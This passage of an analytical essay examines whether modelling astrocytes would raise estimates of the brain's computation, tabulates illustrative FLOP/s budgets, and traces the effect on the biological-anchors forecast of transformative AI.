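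Amodei reasoned from the one-to-one ratio that if modeling an average glial cell takes as much computation as modeling an average neuron, including glia would probably less than double the total. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly said that glia would imply a factor of two, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019* (2019). He added that this would not matter because estimates of the brain's computation are probably wrong by many orders of magnitude. The methods he discussed gave answers about ten orders of magnitude apart.

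Kording's second point holds for any small factor. The notes don't derive the factor of two, though, and Kording's own view of neurons casts doubt on the assumption that a glial cell takes as much computation to model as a neuron. His hunch was that modelling a neuron's firing requires dividing the neuron into pieces of about 10 micrometres, which gives hundreds or perhaps thousands of pieces per cell. He chose that scale because he expects conditions within such a piece to even out quickly, so that one average can describe it. The astrocyte events that Min and colleagues describe are about the same size, so someone who divides neurons this finely has no obvious reason to treat an astrocyte as a single unit.

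### Counting contacts

The main objection to counting cells, which Carlsmith notes, is that an astrocyte may have more connections than a neuron. Oberheim and colleagues estimated in 2006 that one human astrocyte supports and modulates roughly two million synapses, while Carlsmith's figure for a neuron is a thousand or more. Recent reviews such as *Perisynaptic Astrocytic Processes as Communication Hubs and Early Sites of Dysfunction* still give two million as the upper figure.

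These are estimates of how many synapses lie in an astrocyte's territory. *Morphological plasticity of astroglia* explains that they come from the density of synapses and the volume of tissue one astrocyte occupies, which give 270,000 to two million synapses for a human astrocyte and 20,000 to 120,000 for a rodent's. Only 29 to 56% of those synapses touch the astrocyte in the rat's neocortex, although the three-dimensional reconstruction cited in *Glial modulation of synapse development and plasticity* found contact at 86%.

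Two million synapses per astrocyte cannot be typical unless neuroscientists have badly undercounted synapses. Multiplying that figure by the 5 to 8 billion astrocytes in the neocortex gives about 1e16 synapses, at least ten times Carlsmith's figure for the whole brain. Double counting cannot explain the excess, because neighbouring astrocytes' territories barely overlap.

The lack of overlap also limits the objection. If each synapse has roughly one astrocyte beside it, the brain has at most about as many astrocyte contacts as synapses, however large each astrocyte is. If modelling a contact takes as much computation as modelling its synapse, astrocytes would double the budget for synaptic transmission, which is close to Kording's answer. They would add much more only if each contact needed more computation than its synapse, because a model had to update it more often or do more arithmetic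 per update.

### Energy

Carlsmith's other quantitative argument is that glia use little of the brain's energy. Zhu and colleagues estimated in 2012 that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron, and that neurons account for 96% of energy use in the cortex's grey matter. Attwell and Laughlin's 2001 energy budget also attributed nearly all signalling energy to neurons, and the distribution of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, seemed consistent with this. Carlsmith reasons that if glia processed more information than neurons on so little energy, a brain would do better to have more glia than neurons. AI Impacts adds that it would be surprising if the brain's computing elements differed radically in efficiency.

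Direct measurements give astrocytes a much larger share of energy use. Researchers can use nuclear magnetic resonance to follow labelled carbon through a living brain and work out which cells are burning fuel. According to *Astrocytic and neuronal accumulation of elevated extracellular K+*, such studies in humans and rodents have consistently attributed 20 to 25% of the cortex's oxidative metabolism to glia, almost certainly astrocytes. The Attwell budgets gave glia only part of a 4% share, for recycling glutamate. *Computational Flux Balance Analysis Predicts that Stimulation of Energy Metabolism in Astrocytes* puts the astrocytes' share at up to 30% and says the low estimates leave out the energy astrocytes spend taking up potassium released by firing neurons.

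This nearly removes the gap in energy use between the two kinds of cell. Von Bartheld and colleagues give 10 to 20 billion neurons for the cortical grey matter. If 5 to 8 billion astrocytes use 20 to 25% of the energy and the neurons use the rest, an average astrocyte uses between about a third and 1.4 times as much as an average neuron. Zhu's 3% is an average over all non-neuronal cells, but even if astrocytes were a fifth of those cells and accounted for all of their energy use, each would use only 15% as much as a neuron.

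The revised share is not settled. *Brain Energy Metabolism in Ischemic Stroke* puts astrocytes at 10 to 15% of the brain's energy needs. The split between astrocytes and neurons also depends on how energy use is counted, because astrocytes take up most of the brain's glucose and pass much of it on to neurons as lactate (*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*). Estimates for neurons are changing too, since *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that spikes use significantly less energy than the standard budgets predicted.

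A larger energy share does not show that astrocytes compute more. Most of the difference may come from clearing potassium, which is support work. But neurons also use much of their energy to pump ions so that they stay ready to fire, and Carlsmith counts that as part of the energy used for signalling. We can't tell from either cell type's energy use how much goes to processing and how much to upkeep.

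Even an accurate energy budget would be a weak guide to FLOP/s. Carlsmith himself observes, when discussing learning, that systems using very little energy can take a great deal of computation to model. His figures for firing decisions differ by a factor of ten thousand for the same neuron using the same energy, depending only on how much detail the model includes. Calcium spreading through a branching cell uses almost no energy, but a detailed simulation has to calculate its concentration repeatedly at many points. A crude model could require far less computation and might do just as well, but the energy figures don't show which model the task requires.

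### The appeal to experts

Carlsmith writes that his guess about all the other signalling mechanisms comes primarily from a sense that computational neuroscientists treat spikes, synapses and synaptic change as the main vehicle of information processing. The evidence he looked at on speed, precision and numbers seemed compatible with that view, so he was "inclined to defer to it". He allows that the view may have come from "outdated assumptions and/or experimental limitations" rather than good evidence.

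A philosopher surveying a field he does not work in can reasonably defer to specialists, but Carlsmith's case for doing so here is weak. Several experts indicated that many in the field would not emphasise the other mechanisms, but he says in an endnote that their comments are not publicly documented. He also refers to experts who have formed an opinion. That leaves out the undecided, and Zador expected many neuroscientists to say that nobody knows how much computation the brain's tasks require. None of the 25 people Carlsmith thanks by name for conversations about neuroscience is known mainly for work on glia.

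Zador has expressed doubts about glia, but he said his views on which mechanisms matter came mainly from "gut feeling and scientific aesthetic". Kording remarked that people will often take a philosophical position without much evidence if it makes their own research more important. That is a reason to discount both neuron specialists who dismiss astrocytes and astrocyte specialists who call them computational units. AI Impacts provides only limited independent support, since Carlsmith takes part of his energy argument from it.

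Carlsmith lists other signalling mechanisms, prominently glia and neuromodulation, among the reasons his range could be too low, but he does not think this possibility should determine the estimate. In discussing learning, he says that being unable to rule out a large compute requirement is no reason to make it one's best guess, and the same reply applies to glia.

### Whether opinion has shifted since 2020

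Researchers who study astrocytes now make stronger claims than Carlsmith reported, as do some theorists from outside that field. Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, who developed the memory model, work on the mathematics of networks and machine learning. But Carlsmith deferred to the opinion of computational neuroscientists in general, and none of this establishes what they now believe.

The experiments are a better reason to revise Carlsmith's view than any count of opinions. He rated the evidence that glia matter to the brain's tasks as moderate, partly because of one study in zebrafish, and the later work on zebrafish and mice should raise that rating. Norepinephrine has also been found to act through astrocytes, so his two prominent candidates, neuromodulation and glia, are partly the same mechanism. Estimating them separately risks counting that mechanism twice.

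Carlsmith's judgement about how much compute glia add should change less. Much of the new evidence concerns broad signals that switch the state of a circuit, which Zador thought would take little compute to model. The energy argument is now much weaker, but the limit on contacts still makes a modest addition the natural default. Carlsmith's probabilities also allow for a larger addition, since he gives about a 25% chance that a model with a unit for every neuron and synapse would need more than 1e17 FLOP/s. His stated reasons include dendrites, learning and mistakes he has not thought of, but not glia. If astrocytes turned out to need a lot of compute, that would be another reason to take the 25% seriously, and perhaps to raise it.

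## How many FLOP/s astrocytes might need, and what that does to forecasts

Modelling astrocytes could add 5% to Carlsmith's central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s or multiply it by 300, depending on how one counts. Nobody knows how much detail about astrocytes a model needs to perform the brain's tasks, so the budgets below are only illustrations. They assume 1e11 neurons and 3e10 astrocytes.

### Budgets under different counting rules

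The simplest assumption is that an astrocyte needs as many FLOP/s as a neuron. Dividing 1e15 FLOP/s among 1e11 neurons gives 1e4 FLOP/s each. At that rate, 3e10 astrocytes would need 3e14 FLOP/s, raising the total by 30%.

A second rule adds some arithmetic each time a spike reaches a synapse. The brain's synapses receive 1e13 to 1e15 spikes a second, so ten extra FLOP per spike adds 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s. This rule suits an astrocyte that adjusts each synapse according to its use, but it leaves out calcium events that occur without spikes.

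Another estimate starts from the equations physiologists use for calcium. Musotto, Wanderlingh and Pioggia (2025) compare the main ones in *Ca2+ waves in astrocytes*. The De Young-Keizer model of 1992 follows the channels that release calcium inside the cell through eight possible states, which takes seven equations, not counting calcium itself. In 1994, Yue-Xian Li and John Rinzel reduced the model to two variables, the calcium level and the fraction of channels that calcium has not yet shut, by treating the fastest chemical steps as instantaneous. Computing one time step of their model takes roughly 30 to 40 arithmetic operations. Rounding up to 100 operations and assuming 100 steps a second gives 1e4 FLOP/s per astrocyte and 3e14 FLOP/s for all the brain's astrocytes, which matches the first rule's result only by coincidence.

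This last budget treats calcium as uniform throughout the cell. If each astrocyte has 1,000 compartments and each needs its own copy of the equations, the budget becomes 3e17 FLOP/s, which is above the top of Carlsmith's range. An astrocyte could fit 1,000 compartments, since a flat section through its territory has room for about 150 patches of 52 square micrometres, the median size of a calcium event in the mouse auditory cortex. But this does not show that an astrocyte has 1,000 independent compartments, or that neurons respond to the differences between them.

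A hundred updates a second is also generous for a signal that lasts seconds. Updating each compartment once a second would lower the estimate to 3e15 FLOP/s. A model could also do arithmetic only when a calcium event occurs, as Carlsmith assumes for spikes at synapses. If each compartment had one event a minute and each event took 100 FLOP, the total would be 5e13 FLOP/s.

| Counting rule | Working | Added FLOP/s | New total, relative to 1e15 |
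|---|---|---|---|
| Same cost as a neuron | 3e10 × 1e4 | 3e14 | 1.3 times |
| Ten FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1e13–1e15 × 10 | 1e14–1e16 | 1.1 to 11 times |
| One calcium model per astrocyte | 3e10 × 100 steps × 100 FLOP | 3e14 | 1.3 times |
| 1,000 compartments, 100 updates a second | 3e13 × 100 × 100 FLOP | 3e17 | about 300 times |
| 1,000 compartments, one update a second | 3e13 × 1 × 100 FLOP | 3e15 | 4 times |
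| 1,000 compartments, one event a minute | 3e13 × 1/60 × 100 FLOP | 5e13 | 1.05 times |

The last three rows describe the same astrocytes with the same compartments, yet they differ by a factor of 6,000. The estimate therefore depends on how many compartments act independently and how often a model must update them. Experiments could settle the number of independent compartments, but the required update rate also depends on how crude a model can be and still perform the brain's tasks.

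### What astrocytes cost in a real simulation

Jiang, Aćimović and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling neuron-astrocyte interactions in neural networks using distributed simulation*, directly measured how much astrocytes add to a simulation's computing load. They added astrocytes to NEST, a widely used simulator of spiking neurons, representing each one with a version of the Li-Rinzel model that has a single calcium level for the whole cell. Their test networks had equal numbers of neurons and astrocytes. They compared these with the same networks using dummy astrocytes, which sent neurons a constant current and calculated nothing.

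The working astrocytes increased the time spent updating cells by 81 to 112%. An astrocyte with one calcium level therefore takes about as long to update as a simple spiking neuron, which supports the first rule in the table. With three astrocytes for every ten neurons, as assumed here, the increase would be roughly 24 to 34%.

These running times, though, partly reflect how the simulator works. NEST updates astrocytes at the short time steps neurons need, at least 5,000 a second, and its integration method evaluates the equations about six times per step. By the operation count above, that is about 1e6 FLOP/s per astrocyte, a hundred times the figure in the table. Scaled to the whole brain, it would be 3e16 FLOP/s. Much of this arithmetic is probably unnecessary, because astrocytes produced only about 0.5 to 4 calcium events a minute in the brain-slice measurements that Jiang and colleagues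 collected.

Simulations on four computing nodes took 61.5% longer when each neuron could receive signals from up to 100 astrocytes instead of 10, largely because the processors had to exchange more messages. An estimate in FLOP/s doesn't account for this communication or for memory. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, whose neuron model he uses, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connections in a brain-scale simulation and had to regenerate them at every time step. If astrocytes have many separate compartments, storing their states and settings could be a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic.

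### How brain FLOP/s enters the biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to predict when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one whose copies together would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, then when that much would become affordable. For the first estimate, she used six biological quantities, or anchors, and gave each a probability of being the right guide.

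| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight | Effect of a tenfold rise in brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% | 10 times |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 20% | 63 times |
| Genome: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% | 10 times |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | 63 times |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 15% | 63 times |
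| Evolution: the computation of all ancestral nervous systems | 1e41 | 10% | none |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training needs more than any anchor implies.

Brain FLOP/s matters most to the three neural network anchors. They start from the computation that the finished model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra's median for this is 1e16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she judged the network designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain's. The cost of training is then:

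**Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8**

F is the FLOP per subjective second. H is the horizon, which is how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. It runs from one second to about 17 minutes for the short-horizon anchor and up to 32 years for the long-horizon one. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The model needs K × P^0.8 horizons of experience, where K is a constant taken from existing systems.

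Cotra makes P proportional to F, because in most types of network each parameter takes part in a roughly fixed number of operations. A larger F therefore increases both the computation per second of training and the number of seconds required, so the total rises as F × F^0.8, or F^1.8. Doubling F multiplies training computation by about 3.5, and a tenfold rise multiplies it by 63, which Cotra rounds to about a hundred.

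The genome anchor uses the same F but fixes P at 7.5e8, so its total rises only in proportion to F. The lifetime anchor multiplies brain FLOP/s by a billion seconds and adjusts for less efficient learning, so its total also rises proportionally. Human astrocytes don't affect the evolution anchor, because Cotra assumed the average ancestor was about as powerful as a nematode worm.

Applying the exponent of 1.8 to astrocytes assumes that they add parameters as well as arithmetic. That would make sense if they store memories. If they mostly broadcast slow signals that set the state of a circuit, a model could represent them with few extra parameters, and training computation would grow only slightly faster than F.

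The correction for astrocytes should be smaller if they also raise the estimates for animal brains. Cotra checked her framework against animals, and by her figures the models of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. With higher estimates for animal brains, the framework would rank the same models lower against animals, even though their actual abilities hadn't changed. That would be a reason to reduce the factor of ten that Cotra added for inefficient designs, which would cancel some of the increase from astrocytes.

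### How long the delay would be

Effective compute, the computation available for training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, grows by some factor g each year. If brain FLOP/s rises by a factor m, the delay in years is the time that effective compute needs to grow by m^1.8:

**Delay = 1.8 × log(m) / log(g)**

A 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that Cotra expected growth of 3.6 times a year and that actual growth was 10.7 times a year. At the expected rate, a doubling of brain FLOP/s would cause a delay of log(3.5)/log(3.6), or about one year.

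The figure of 3.6 may be too high for the later years of Cotra's forecast. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, she assumed that after 2025, the efficiency of algorithms would double every two to three years, the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and spending would double every two years. Together, these assumptions imply growth of about 2.5 times a year, so the table includes that rate too.

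| Rise in brain FLOP/s | Rise in training FLOP | Delay at 2.5 times a year | Delay at 3.6 times a year | Delay at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 0.5 years | 0.4 years | 0.2 years |
| 2 times | 3.5 times | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
| 10 times | 63 times | 4.5 years | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 100 times | 4,000 times | 9.0 years | 6.5 years | 3.5 years |
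| 300 times | 29,000 times | 11.2 years | 8.0 years | 4.3 years |

The first row assumes one calcium model per astrocyte. The last row needs the most FLOP/s, with 1,000 compartments updated 100 times a second, but it makes the forecast date only about a decade later, even at the slowest rate of growth.

These delays apply to the neural network anchors. In the weighted average of all six anchors, a tenfold rise in brain FLOP/s multiplies the training requirement by about 29, which adds 2.6 years at the expected growth rate and 1.4 at the measured one. But the formula assumes growth continues at a constant rate. Cotra capped spending on a training run at 1% of the largest economy's output, and expected the price of computation to level off after falling a millionfold. Once growth slows, each further factor of ten takes longer, so a hundredfold error could delay the more demanding anchors by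 much more than the table shows.

### What the forecast got wrong

Cotra's median date was around 2050, which now looks much too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error mainly to underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured gain was 200%, or a tripling. Her forecasts of spending and of the price of computation were fairly close, although she didn't account for training runs getting longer.

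The error began with Cotra's evidence, which came mostly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They found that matching AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers cannot optimise directly for a task that no system yet performs. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, later research showed that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

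The retrospective describes the gap between the systems of 2020 and the anchors as about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in 21.6 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in 11.7 years, about ten years sooner. At the rate Cotra expected, her estimate of brain FLOP/s would have to be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand to cause an error that large. Allowing for glia would also have made the forecast later, when it was already too late.

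The growth figures come from a report card that John Crox published in 2025. He used data from Epoch AI to assess a later version of the framework, in which Tom Davidson had added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that with these data Davidson's model puts human-level AI in 2030, but this overstates the effect of growth. Crox calculated that faster growth alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from lowering the training requirement from 1e36 FLOP to 2e32, a figure he inferred from how much AI research he thought the systems of 2024 could already automate. If he is right, Davidson's requirement was 5,000 times too high. Correcting it would be a slightly larger change than the 4,000-fold rise in training computation that a hundredfold larger brain estimate would cause, and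 in the opposite direction.

### Forecasting from what AI can already do

The leading AI systems of late 2026 have no part modelled on astrocytes, yet they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a machine can do such tasks without simulating astrocytes. But Carlsmith's question covers every cognitive task the brain can perform, and these systems still do some of them badly. Cotra pointed out in 2020 that GPT-3 had been trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text and was still less useful than a person in nearly every job involving language. Nobody has shown that the lack of astrocytes explains such weaknesses.

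Kozachkov and colleagues derived a transformer as a limiting case of their neuron-astrocyte network, so one could argue that the systems already do something astrocyte-like. The derivation concerns what the equations can express. Even if the equivalence holds in the brain, it gives no reason to add separate FLOP/s for astrocytes to a system that already has the transformer's operations, since engineers arrived at the transformer without modelling calcium.

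Forecasts depend less on brain estimates than they once did. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the use of these estimates back to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who based their predictions on when computers would match the brain's operations per second. In 1988 Moravec predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. If such a forecast depends only on the price of hardware, it is very sensitive to glia. With prices halving every 2.5 years, a tenfold larger brain estimate delays it by more than eight years. Cotra's forecast is less sensitive because spending also grows and algorithms improve.

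Many forecasters now start from measurements of AI systems. METR, an evaluation group, measures how long people take to do the tasks that AI can complete, and Epoch AI maintains a general index of AI capabilities. Forecasters at AI Futures Project have guessed that AI will seriously speed up its own development once it can handle tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months. Three months after releasing its forecasting model, AI Futures Project reported that one of its forecasters had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A forecast that extrapolates from the tasks AI can complete doesn't use an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, so a discovery about astrocytes wouldn't change it.
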